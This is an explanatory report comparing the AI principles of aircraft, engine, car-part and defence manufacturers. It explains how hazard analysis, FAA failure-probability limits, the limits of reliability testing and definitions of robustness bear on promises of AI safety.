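# AI principles published by makers of safety-critical machines: what they require and what they leave out

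## The companies, their documents and the terms they share

AI principles are short public statements of the standards a company sets for its artificial intelligence. They are not law, and most set no penalty for breaking them. Technology companies published the best-known early examples. Industrial firms, including makers of aircraft, jet engines, car brakes and weapons, began publishing their own in about 2019.

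These firms differ from a maker of search engines in the harm their mistakes can cause. Rolls-Royce's *Our AI ethics breakthrough stems from our strong safety culture* cites the engine maker's products that carry people at more than 550 miles per hour at 35,000 feet and those that supply power to hospitals. Engineers call such products safety-critical systems, meaning that their failure or wrong behaviour can kill or injure people or cause grave damage. Autopilots and emergency brakes are safety-critical, and a chatbot that answers staff questions at the same company is not, but a single list of principles often covers all three.

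Eight companies and one trade body wrote the texts compared below. Airbus and Boeing build airliners and military aircraft. Rolls-Royce makes jet engines, and Thales, a French group, makes flight electronics, air traffic control systems and passport gates. Bosch and Continental are German suppliers of car parts. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman are US weapons makers. The trade body is the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), which represents US aerospace and defence manufacturers.

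### Approval before AI

Aviation has one of the most formal approval processes of any industry. It starts with hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm. For example, a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust forward to slow an aircraft after landing, could open in mid-flight. For each hazard, engineers work out how it could arise, how bad the result would be and how rare it must be for the design to be acceptable. Hazards with worse results must be rarer.

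Engineers derive requirements from that analysis. For example, the reverser must stay locked unless the wheels bear the aircraft's weight, and no single broken sensor may unlock it. Engineers then test the design against each requirement on benches, in simulators and in the air. Finally, a regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examines the evidence and grants certification, its formal finding that the product meets the safety rules. The process for cars is looser. European authorities approve a model before anyone can sell it, while in the United States the manufacturer certifies its own cars and the regulator checks afterwards.

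DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, grades each piece of software from A to E by the worst effect its failure could have. At the upper grades, the maker must show which requirement each piece of code serves and which test checks each requirement.

Safety work continues after certification. Boeing's *2026 Global Sustainability Report* (2026) describes a safety management system that finds new hazards using data from the fleet in service, employees' reports and audits. The heads of Boeing's business units review the risks and choose which ones go to the chief executive, who holds reviews at least bimonthly. Lockheed Martin runs a system of the same name. A safety-critical manufacturer therefore already has a process for managing product safety, with named people responsible for it and an outside body to judge it, before it writes anything about AI.

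AI makes the requirements stage of that process harder, as the Aerospace Industries Association's *AI Flight Plan* (2025) explains. Aerospace engineers have traditionally tested systems against clearly defined specifications. When a system learns from examples, nobody writes such a specification, and the training data "essentially becomes the system specification". Tests can show that the system gave the right answers on the cases tried, but no one can trace an output to a written rule, as engineers could with the reverser lock. The AIA adds that some AI systems give different outputs for the same input, that some go on learning after delivery, and that rare situations may be missing from the training data.

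Standards for such systems have been slow to arrive. Thales' *Trustworthy AI*, a position paper of June 2026, describes a working group at EUROCAE, the European body that writes aviation equipment standards. Airbus, Thales and the US supplier Collins Aerospace lead the group, and the FAA and EASA take part. It published a list of concerns in 2021 and a classification of AI types in 2024. Its standard for developing and certifying aircraft products that contain AI, ED-324, was still "expected in 2026" when the paper was published. Most of the companies' principles therefore date from years when no certification standard for AI had been finished, which probably explains part of their appeal.

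### The vocabulary

The lists use about a dozen terms. Most of them can be explained with one example, a function that finds the runway in a camera image and keeps the aircraft on the centreline.

A *learned function* is one whose behaviour engineers fitted to data and then froze. A *learning function* keeps changing in service, which makes it much harder to certify, because the version in use is no longer the one the regulator examined. A function's *operational design domain* is the stated set of conditions (weather, speed, place, inputs) in which it should work, such as daylight landings on paved runways. *Reliability* is behaving consistently as intended within those conditions. *Robustness* is keeping acceptable performance when inputs or conditions differ from those the engineers expected, for example because of a smeared lens or snow over the runway markings.

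*Explainability* is the ability to give a person the reasons for an output in a form that person can use. A pilot with four seconds needs a different explanation from an accident investigator with a year. *Traceability* means having records that let someone follow an output back to its data, model version and design decisions. *Human oversight* covers any way people supervise the system before, during or after it acts. *Override* is narrower. It is a person's power to stop or replace the system's action in time to affect the outcome. *Accountability* means that a named party must answer for an outcome to someone who can impose consequences. *Bias* is a systematic error, such as always placing the centreline a metre too far left. It is *unfair bias* when it disadvantages a group of people, as when a passport gate fails more often for people with darker skin.

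The companies use these terms differently. Thales, which offers the fullest set of definitions and takes most of them from standards bodies and governments, quotes an international standard that defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance "under all circumstances", which no aircraft part could literally do. The meaning of accountability varies even more, so a promise of accountability may mean different things in different lists. Thales uses the term to mean giving a technical account of how a decision came about, and uses "responsibility" to mean identifying who is liable. The AIA ties accountability to compliance with the law and to an organisation taking responsibility for its systems. Rolls-Royce wants a business owner for each system.

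### Lists of values

Most of the texts are lists of values that state what the company believes or intends and require no proof. Airbus gives the fullest wording of its list in *Human rights*, an undated page on its website. Its six principles, set out in eleven sentences, are safety first, wellbeing and sustainability, human agency and oversight, accountability and transparency, fairness, and data privacy and governance. They cover both the AI that Airbus develops and the AI that it deploys. Airbus also sells weapons, and it presents the principles as a way of building human rights and the law of armed conflict into its AI. *Introducing our Ethics & Compliance Programme* lists the six names again, next to the company's rules on bribery, lobbying and export control. In both places the principles belong to the compliance side of the company, and neither page connects them to the certification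 of an aircraft.

Boeing's list is the shortest. *Shaping AI for the Sky* (2025), an article by a company writer published on 18 December, lists safety, reliability, explainability, privacy and human oversight in half a sentence and does not define them. Boeing splits its AI work into one area for running the business and another for products and customers, and applies its principles to every AI initiative. Most of the article concerns the first area, including more than 70 generative AI tools for employees. The chapters on governance, ethics and data privacy in Boeing's sustainability report, published seven months later, do not mention the five principles.

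Bosch launched its code early, in February 2020, at its own technology conference in Berlin. The launch release, *AI code of ethics*, sets out five guidelines of a sentence or two each. The code applies to AI in Bosch products, and Bosch planned to include it in AI training for 20,000 employees over the following two years. Bosch's *In brief* adds four criteria for use, one of them respect for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a "red line" that forbids any AI to trade some people's lives against others'. The code also describes three ways of dividing decisions between people and machines. One lets a person override the system at any time, and another does not let people intervene.

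Continental's *Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, also undated, is longer. Its nine sections cover hiring tools and employee monitoring as well as autonomous vehicles. The code places most duties on "AI Owners", the executives responsible for developing or adopting a system. On its website, Continental introduces the code by saying that AI decisions "must always be nondiscriminatory", but in the code itself it calls the guidelines non-binding, says that it "aspires" to them, and suggests that they may one day form the basis of a binding policy.

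Thales began in 2019 with TrUE AI, a label that stands for transparent, reliable, understandable and ethical. In 2022 it published a charter that covers digital technology in general, and Thales' *Digital Ethics Charter* (2025) is the October 2025 edition. Its ten commitments apply to every Thales employee. Two concern control and transparency of AI, a third concerns discriminatory bias, and the others range from encryption to eco-design and staff training. The 2025 edition still presents applying eco-design to all new products "by 2023" as a future goal and doesn't say whether Thales met it. Thales evidently doesn't check every old promise when it issues a new edition.

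### A checklist that asks for evidence

In September 2020, Rolls-Royce announced that it had an AI ethics framework that any organisation could use, in both critical and non-critical applications (Rolls-Royce, 2020). It published the Aletheia Framework that December, with a press release titled *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Rolls-Royce, 2020). According to Caroline Gorski, who then ran the company's data laboratory, Rolls-Royce wanted outsiders to use, criticise and improve the framework from the start (*Updated AI ethics toolkit publishing in December*, 2021). The second version, published in December 2021, added a tool for finding bias.

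Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework 2.0* consists of 32 items, most of them stating what a project "shall" do. Nine concern social impact, twelve accuracy and trust, and eleven governance. Item 10 requires a formal risk analysis of hazards to human safety. Item 14 concerns how much better the AI's forecasts or decisions are than a person's. Items 16 to 20 describe five checks that run while the system is in use. According to Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework*, a team must produce evidence for each item that approvers or auditors can examine. A team can therefore fail to meet these items, whereas a principle such as "safety first" is too general to fail.

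Rolls-Royce uses the framework in its own business but offers it to others for free, without any warranty. The list covers the design of the application and its outputs, but not the algorithms themselves. Item 28, on confidential information, and item 29, on cyber security, have identical wording, so the 32 items contain only 31 different demands, and the cyber security item covers only confidential information.

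### Lists that suppliers took from a customer

Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman took their principles from their main buyer. On 24 February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five principles for AI, on the recommendation of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. JAIC's *AI Ethical Principles* (2021), from the department's AI office of the time, confirms that they apply to combat and non-combat functions. The wording comes from the US Department of Defense's *A Closer Look* and, for the end of the list, from AQMeN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a copy held by a British research network:

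- *Responsible*: the department's personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- *Traceable*: the relevant personnel understand the technology and how it works, with the help of auditable methods, data sources and documentation.
- *Reliable*: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
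- *Governable*: the department designs AI so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and so that someone can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

The US Department of Defense's five AI principles are promises about its own conduct, and some do not fit a contractor that adopts them. The first, for example, commits military personnel to exercise care, not the engineers who sell to them. The principles also depend on the department's continued interest. Its official report of adopting them, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, is now in a historical collection on its website, and the Pentagon changed course in 2026.

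Lockheed Martin's *Product Lifecycle, AI & Innovation*, last updated in May 2026, still lists all five words. It also refers to an internal corporate policy on AI and an ethics advisory committee with members from every business area. Lockheed Martin's *Leading Innovations in AI and Machine Learning* names the department's principles as the company's guide. Northrop Grumman's undated *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* repeats the five and adds that the company's AI will be "auditable and protected against threats". The department's own definitions already include auditable methods and security tests, so this adds less than it seems to.

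### Advice to the industry

In its 17-page *AI Flight Plan*, dated April 2025, the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), a trade body, advises aerospace companies on how to govern their AI. Experts from member companies wrote the paper, according to the AIA's *AIA Unveils AI Flight Plan Documenting Best Practices for AI Governance*. It covers AI in business operations, in design work and in the products that customers receive. The AIA proposes seven principles: trust, accountability, objectivity, transparency and traceability, safety and reliability, security, and governance. The principles bind only members that adopt them. Thales' 2026 paper is also advisory, although a single company published it. It sorts 23 principles under four pillars (validity and safety, security, transparency and explainability, and responsibility) for executives, engineers and lawyers at any organisation, and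 refers readers to the Charter for Thales' own commitments.

### What the documents name

The table compares ten documents on ten topics. "Named" means a listed principle, commitment or checklist item, or the explanation attached to it, states the point. "Implied" means the point appears only elsewhere in the document, such as in an example or an executive's remark, or follows from a broader phrase or a borrowed definition. "Absent" means neither applies. TrUE AI has no separate row because Thales' 2026 paper incorporates it.

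| Document | Safety | Robustness or reliability | Explainability | Human oversight | Explicit override | Accountability | Fairness | Privacy | Social effects | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus, six principles | named | named | named | named | named | named | named | named | named | named |
| Boeing, five principles | named | named | named | named | absent | implied | absent | named | implied | absent |
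| Thales, Charter | implied | named | implied | named | implied | absent | named | named | named | named |
| Thales, 2026 paper | named | named | named | named | implied | named | named | named | named | named |
| Rolls-Royce, Aletheia 2.0 | named | named | implied | implied | absent | named | named | named | named | implied |
| Bosch, code | named | named | named | named | named | absent | implied | implied | named | named |
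| Continental, code | named | implied | named | named | implied | named | named | named | named | named |
| Aerospace Industries Association, seven principles | named | named | named | implied | implied | named | named | implied | implied | implied |
| Lockheed Martin | implied | named | implied | implied | implied | implied | named | absent | absent | absent |
| Northrop Grumman | implied | named | implied | implied | implied | implied | named | absent | implied | absent |
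| Named, of 10 documents | 7 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Named, of 8 separate lists | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Some cells in the table are judgement calls. The AIA has a chapter on human oversight, which mentions override, but neither is among its seven principles. Rolls-Royce asks in item 13 for a clear statement of whether the human or the AI ranks higher, and a project could satisfy that item by ranking the AI higher. In its Charter, Thales mostly uses "safer" to mean secure against attack, and covers physical safety only through a risk analysis for systems in which nobody can intervene in real time. Bosch covers fairness and privacy through the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects both.

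The first row of totals shows fairness in more documents than safety because that row counts the same list twice. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman share one set of principles, in which "equitable" is a heading and safety is part of the definition of "reliable", and Thales has two rows. The last row counts each shared list once and treats Thales as a single author. Safety and reliability then appear in seven of the eight lists, and explainability and fairness in six. All but two of the documents at least imply human override, but only Airbus and Bosch include a person's power to overrule the machine in their principles.

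The principles differ more by nationality than by industry. All five European companies name effects on society and four of them name the environment, while none of the four American organisations names either. The most likely reason is that the two groups drew on different sources. In 2019 an expert group of the European Commission, which included Bosch, published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Their seven requirements include human agency and oversight, and societal and environmental well-being. Continental cites the guidelines, Thales quotes them throughout, Rolls-Royce refers to them in its first item, and two of Airbus' six headings match them almost word for word. The AIA asks companies to take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", which is the US Defense Department's exact phrase, and the position it builds on that phrase also comes from the Department. When two lists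 share a source, their agreement is weak evidence that the companies thought the matter through separately.

A cell marked "absent" is also weak evidence about what happens inside a company. Fairness is missing from Boeing's five public principles, yet weeks before the article appeared, the company was advertising for someone to oversee the testing of AI in its engineering programmes. The advertisement, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Lead*, lists "fairness/bias" among the things to test, along with robustness, explainability and privacy. Lockheed Martin's internal policy may likewise go well beyond five adjectives. Conversely, a cell marked "named" may reflect very little text. Lockheed Martin is marked as naming fairness because of the single word "equitable", while Continental has a full section on it, which tells managers to ask the vendor of a hiring tool whether its training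 data could lead to discrimination by age, race, nationality or disability.

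## What a promise of safety commits a company to

Most of the lists promise safety, but few define it. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", which matches how aviation engineers use the word "safety". No aircraft is free of risk, so the definition allows some, and somebody has to judge how much is acceptable. The definition also concerns the use of AI, so nobody can call an algorithm safe without knowing where it is used and who relies on it.

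Safety is a property of the whole system in its setting. For software that looks for cracks in photographs of jet engine turbine blades, that system includes the engine, the inspector and the maintenance schedule. Suppose the software misses one crack in a hundred. Using it may be safe if an inspector also studies every photograph and looks again before a missed crack could grow dangerous. If the airline lets the same software decide alone and doubles the time between inspections, people may die.

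### Reliability, security and "AI safety"

A reliable function can be unsafe. The thrust reverser lock described earlier releases only when the wheels bear the aircraft's weight. An aircraft that touches down lightly on a flooded runway may not press hard enough on its wheels for the sensors to register a landing, so the lock holds. Every part has worked as its designers specified, but the crew runs out of runway because the requirement was wrong.

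An unreliable function can also be safe. Crack-finding software that passes the third of photographs it can't classify to an inspector is little more than a nuisance. Boeing takes this approach with what it calls smart models, which it trains to give no answer when they lack data. This is safe only if someone else has time to take over. An inspector in a hangar does, but a pilot seconds from touchdown may not.

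Security differs from safety in intent. Habli treats unintended harm as an accident and malicious harm as a security event, and Thales makes nearly the same distinction. An engineer can estimate how often a sensor breaks, but not how often someone will put a sticker on a road sign to fool a car's camera, because attackers do not strike at random. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which describes one accepted way to show that an airliner's systems are safe, excludes sabotage from the external events that manufacturers must consider.

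AI laboratories use the phrase "AI safety" more broadly. They usually mean keeping general-purpose models from helping people build weapons, deceiving their developers or escaping human control. Other writers include bias, misinformation and threats to democracy. Habli takes these social harms seriously whether or not they count as AI safety, but complains of an "unhealthy fixation on existential threats" and wants AI safety to build on the methods of safety-critical industries. Those methods start from a stated purpose for the system. Habli considers them feasible, though hard, for AI with one job, and much harder for a general-purpose model, whose developers often avoid specifying a purpose. An aerospace company that lists "safety" as a principle for all its AI makes the same promise about a tool that detects cracks and an office assistant built on a language model, but it has an established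 method for keeping that promise only for the crack detector.

### Four promises compared

Airbus opens its list with "Safety first". In *Fundamental to responsible business conduct*, it calls safety its top priority and promises "the highest standards of reliability and dependability to protect lives and property". Airbus therefore explains safety largely by reliability, but the reverser lock was fully reliable. An engineer cannot test a system against "highest", and Airbus doesn't say how to decide whether a system is safe enough, or who decides. It does mention a governance framework meant to ensure that every AI application it develops or deploys is safe and robust.

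Boeing does not define safety in its AI principles, but its general safety policy is more concrete. In it, Boeing (2025) commits to eliminating or mitigating risks from its products, meeting all applicable regulations, and letting employees report hazards without fear of retaliation. Regulations contain thresholds, so the policy indirectly commits Boeing to some. The policy does not mention AI, so a reader has to assume that it covers a learned function like any other component.

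Thales borrows its wording on safety from the European Commission's expert group. It says a safe system does what it should "without harming living beings or the environment", which is broader than the FAA's concern with the aircraft, its occupants and other people such as ground crew. Thales adds that safety measures should grow with the risk, and that developers should build and test them in advance where they foresee particularly high risk. It attaches no number to this rule for how much effort to spend, and does not say who applies it.

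Rolls-Royce's Aletheia Framework requires a formal risk analysis in item 10 but sets no threshold. According to *The Aletheia Framework 2.0 FAQ*, the evidence must be strong enough to satisfy whoever reviews the product and signs it off. Teams may skip an item if they give a reason, though Rolls-Royce warns that a superficial assessment will have little value.

None of the four companies publishes a figure for acceptable risk in its AI. A manufacturer could fairly point to the FAA's figures for systems installed on an aircraft, but those figures do not cover a tool that inspects engines in a hangar.

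### A hazard analysis, step by step

Rolls-Royce makes such a tool. Its inspectors use a borescope, a camera on a thin probe, to see inside an engine without taking it apart, and AI software marks and measures features in the pictures. Rolls-Royce has published its answers to the Aletheia items for this project. Suppose a version of the tool looks for cracks.

Engineers begin by defining the hazard, which here is an engine that returns to service with a crack that will break a part before the next inspection. The software can cause this by missing the crack or measuring it too short. Other possible causes are a dirty lens, a blade that nobody photographed, a picture filed under the wrong engine, or an inspector who approves too quickly. Defining the hazard as "the model misses a crack" is too narrow because it excludes these other causes. A false alarm belongs in a separate entry because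 it costs the airline money and may lead to a needless repair, but leaves no dangerous crack in the engine.

Next they ask how bad the result could be. The FAA sorts failures into classes by their effects and sets a maximum probability for every class except failures with no effect on safety.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
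| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

If a turbine blade breaks but stays inside the engine's casing, the aircraft loses one engine. This is probably a major failure, since airliners can keep flying with one engine out. If a piece of the heavy disc that holds the blades breaks off, it can tear through the casing and cut fuel or control lines, which can be catastrophic. The FAA handles burst rotors under separate engine rules and does not apply the table to them, so the one-in-a-billion limit only illustrates the method here.

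The engineers then compare the limit with what their safeguards can achieve. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in 1,000 inspections is of a part with a dangerous crack, that the AI misses one in 100 of these cracks, and that the inspector misses one in 100 of those the AI missed. Both then miss a dangerous crack once in 10 million inspections. If inspections come every 1,000 flight hours and every missed crack ends in a failure, the rate is one failure in 10 billion flight hours, a tenth of the limit. Now suppose that the software stays the same, but the inspector has learned to trust it and approves whatever it shows. The rate rises to one failure in 100 million flight hours, ten times the limit.

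The FAA would not accept the inspector's figure anyway, because it does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on errors by crews or maintenance staff. Instead, it asks manufacturers to verify that people will notice a warning and can reasonably be expected to act on it in time. In 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress pressed the agency to have manufacturers document the pilot response times they assume.

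Rolls-Royce's safeguards are practical. The inspector watches throughout and makes the final decision on the engine, and two operators cross-check the work. The software warns the operators when a result falls outside the expected range or when they have checked fewer parts than the set contains. The company collected training data by inspecting engines of different ages from different airlines, with different equipment and inspectors. It tests the software on pictures that were not in the training data and against a batch that people processed by hand.

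Rolls-Royce's published answer to item 10 is a single sentence about a risk review document that contains scores and mitigating actions. The company does not publish the hazards or the scores, so an outsider cannot check the severity it assigned to a missed defect. For item 14, on how much the AI's insight improves on a person's, it answers that the tool cuts processing time by more than 75%. Rolls-Royce's *Harnessing the power of AI to deliver more Intelligent Engine inspections* puts the saving for some inspections at 80 minutes out of 90. Faster work could let airlines inspect more often, or leave inspectors less time to look. Rolls-Royce does not say in either place whether the tool finds more damage than a person does.

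Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, such as the chance of a type of crack that neither the software nor the inspector has seen before. Somebody must accept it or send the design back. Habli argues that the people exposed to the risk, or representatives they trust, such as regulators, should take part in that judgement, because estimating a risk by calculation does not show that it is acceptable.

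### The origin of one in a billion

The limit for catastrophic failures dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Analysing every hazard together proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each an equal share of that rate, one per billion hours.

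One of the strictest targets in engineering is therefore based on a rough estimate and a round number. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed to meet it have proved acceptably safe in service. European regulators have planned to apply it to electric air taxis over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years flies 90 million hours in total. A failure exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of happening in that time. A hundred different failures, each at the limit, would cause about nine accidents, which is why each one has to be so rare. The FAA says the limit is not a target for the accident rate. It also does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be. Nor does it accept a low calculated probability if experience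 shows that the failure can happen.

The FAA's definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent of each other. This matters for AI because two neural networks trained on the same photographs may both miss the same unusual crack. If a manufacturer installs the second network as a backup for the first, the FAA may not count it as a backup.

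### Why testing cannot show it

A manufacturer might hope to prove the figure by running the system until nobody could doubt it. Suppose that a function fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of surviving it:

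e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For one failure in a billion hours, λ is 0.000000001 and T is about 3 billion hours. One copy of the system, running day and night, would need about 342,000 years to complete the test, or 342 years if a thousand copies ran at once. If the system fails once, the engineers will change it, and the test starts again with the new version.

Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), with a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, a single test unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. They then examined two apparent ways around this problem.

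One way to support a claim of very high reliability is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied this method to six programs from an earlier experiment and calculated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of the software and let the versions vote, assuming the teams will rarely make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared mistakes than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli add that no experiment short enough to carry out could prove independence at the level an aircraft needs.

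They allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A flight control computer takes in ten or more inputs a second, and engineers can't speed up its tests. A system that handles one input a day, when each test takes a tenth of a second, could reach the target after about 16 months of testing. The crack finder comes close to this case, because engineers can feed it stored photographs at high speed. Its target is also much easier, since the inspector shares the work. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than one crack in 100, engineers need to test it on about 300 photographs of cracks without a miss. It is hard to find 300 cracks that vary as much as those in service will, and to know the right answer for each photograph.

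Certifiers deal with the problem by asking for a different kind of evidence. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, and lets manufacturers use what it calls development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. The process must be more rigorous when a failure could do more harm. The software grades in DO-178C are the best-known example. The standard gives no guidance on calculating software reliability from development data, because the available methods gave no results "in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Engineers therefore calculate the probability that a pump will wear out or a wire will break, but for software they show that they worked carefully. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend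 designs with few interacting components, so that mathematical proof and simple reliability models become possible.

The weakness of this answer is that a careful process does not measure the result. Littlewood finds in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". Aviation accepts this gap for conventional software partly because engineers can check the code against written requirements. The industry is still working out substitutes for that check for learned functions, such as controls on training data and strict operating limits.

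### The industry's case for equal treatment

The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) has argued that regulators should make no special demands of AI. It makes this case to them in *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*. The document is undated, but its file name, which has a typo in the year, suggests January 2026.

The AIA wants regulators to judge the system rather than the model. Habli's view of safety supports this, as does the crack-finder example, since a model that misses one crack in 100 can be part of a safe system. But an engineer cannot analyse that system without detailed knowledge of the model. The calculation above depends on how often the model misses cracks and whether it misses the same ones as the inspector. Conventional software also gets close scrutiny in its own right. The AIA's premise is sound if it means that regulators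 should not license or ban models apart from their use. If it means that regulators should not examine how models work, the AIA is asking for less scrutiny of AI than of ordinary code, which conflicts with its own demand for equal treatment.

The central demand is that AI should not face higher safety requirements than a conventional system with the same risk profile. This is hard to dispute as a target. A failure harms passengers just as much when the faulty part is conventional, and a stricter target for AI could keep a safer system out of the cockpit. But AI may need different evidence to show that it meets the same target. The Norwegian assurance company DNV (2026) considers established risk methods a robust starting point, though it argues that a one-time assessment is insufficient because AI does not behave as a fixed, predictable component. The AIA can reply that a learned function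 is fixed once training ends, and that current certification will largely suit it. But it calls for new regulatory approaches for functions that continue to learn, so it accepts that the technology can change what evidence a regulator needs.

"The same risk profile" is also hard to establish. The FAA's probabilities describe failures, and a part has failed when it no longer functions as intended. A crack finder that misses an unfamiliar crack has not failed in that sense, because it still works as it was trained to. The mistake was made in development, which the FAA covers with development assurance and not with a numerical probability. Conventional systems can contain the same kind of mistake, as the reverser lock shows. But an engineer who rereads the rule for the lock can notice that it doesn't account for a flooded runway, and a learned function has no such rule to reread. Much of its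 risk may therefore be impossible to calculate, and a claim that it equals the risk of a conventional system is then a matter of judgement.

The AIA's remaining premise is that regulators should start with low-risk uses and apply what they learn to more critical ones. This would limit the damage from early mistakes and show regulators how people work with AI and which hazards engineers forgot to list. It would reveal little about very rare failures. A million trouble-free hours support a claim of no more than about three failures per million hours, which is 3,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Butler and Finelli warn against extrapolating in this way, because a reliability model that is accurate for moderately reliable software may not be accurate for extremely reliable software.

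A low-risk use may not stay low-risk either. The crack finder only assists while an inspector makes the decision, but its role grows if inspectors stop checking its results or an airline relies on them to inspect less often. Rolls-Royce has already given another AI tool a larger role, using it to judge when to replace an engine component from the actual stress on the part, where engineers used to count flights. According to TechInformed, the company needed regulatory approval because the decision is safety-critical.

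## Robustness and reliability when conditions change

A hazard analysis is valid only while conditions stay close to those in which engineers tested the parts. An AI crack finder that misses one crack in 100 on clean photographs may miss more when the lens is oily. Companies address this by promising that their AI is reliable, robust or, less often, resilient.

Thales defines reliability, robustness and resilience in its 2026 paper. It quotes a standard that defines robustness as steady performance in all circumstances and resilience as quick recovery after an incident. Suppose the function that finds the runway in a camera image has to place the centreline to within a metre. If engineers train it only on summer pictures, it may be right in 999 frames out of 1,000 on dry days but, after snowfall, follow the edge of a ploughed strip ten metres to the side. It is reliable in its usual conditions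 but not robust. Another version, wrong in one frame out of 20 in both sunshine and snow, is robust by the standard's definition because its performance never drops, but it is wrong too often for a pilot to rely on.

Resilience, the ability to recover quickly after a failure, also differs from robustness. A version that fails whenever low sun shines into the camera, but works again as soon as the aircraft turns, is resilient but not robust. Another version that copes with glare is robust, but it lacks resilience if it needs ten minutes to restart after a power cut, because the aircraft will land before it recovers.

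Thales does not fully distinguish reliability from robustness. It also quotes the European Commission's expert group, which says a reliable system works properly "with a range of inputs and in a range of situations", and that is nearly a definition of robustness. It lists robustness under security, next to protection from cyberattacks, which groups natural conditions such as snow with deliberate attacks. Engineers need to separate the two, because they can measure how often bad weather occurs, whereas an attacker will choose the worst input available.

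### Robustness around a single input

Mathematicians have an exact version of robustness for one input at a time. Let f be the function, x an input such as a photograph, and d a measure of how far apart two inputs are. Then f is *locally robust* at x, within distance e, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ e

If the output is a number, such as the position of the centreline, engineers ask that it change by no more than a stated amount.

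A grey photograph of a turbine blade, 200 pixels by 200, consists of 40,000 brightness values between 0 and 255. If each pixel can change by at most 2, most pixels can take five values, so the photograph has about 5^40,000 possible versions, a number with nearly 28,000 digits. Nobody can test them all, but a short proof covers them if the software uses a simple function. For example, the software might multiply each pixel by a weight, add up the results and report a crack if the total is above zero. Changing each pixel by at most 2 then changes the total by at most 2 times the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs. If that sum is 1.2, the total can change by at most 2.4. A photograph that scores 3 would therefore still be reported as cracked after any of these changes, but one that scores 2 might not be.

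A neural network chains many such sums together with non-linear steps between them. The same reasoning still works, but the limits usually get looser with each layer, and the proof can fail for a network that is in fact robust. The European regulator, EASA, discusses these methods in its main guidance on machine learning, a concept paper now in its second issue (March 2024). EASA calls mathematical proof a promising way to show robustness but finds it limited, for now, to "local evaluations". It also suggests using optimisation software to search for an input that breaks the model, then adding that input to the data and retraining.

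Local robustness also does not require the software's answer to be correct. If the software misses the crack in one photograph, local robustness guarantees that it misses the crack in all the neighbouring ones too.

The distance also poorly reflects which changes matter when inspecting an engine. Turning the camera by one degree shifts the whole picture and changes pixels along every edge by far more than two levels, though an inspector would hardly notice. A faint crack may darken a few dozen pixels by only two levels. Photographs with and without the crack then lie within distance e of each other, and a function that is locally robust there must give the same answer for both. Beyond a certain point, requiring more robustness means requiring the software to miss small cracks.

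No function with two possible answers can pass the test for every input. If someone gradually alters a picture of a sound blade until it shows a cracked one, the answer has to change at some point, and inputs close to that point fail because a small disturbance can change their answer. A third answer, "refer to the inspector", can cover the inputs between the other two, so that a small disturbance never turns "crack" directly into "no crack".

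### What the bare word leaves blank

Airbus promises AI that is safe and robust, but doesn't say what the AI must be robust against. An engineer testing this promise would need to know which disturbances count, how to measure performance and how much loss is acceptable. For the crack finder, a complete requirement, with invented numbers, might read: "When oil or soot hides up to a tenth of the picture and the camera is up to five degrees off its standard angle, the software shall find at least 97% of cracks longer than a millimetre and raise no more than five false alarms per 100 sound blades." People can dispute these numbers, and a test can show that the software fails to meet them.

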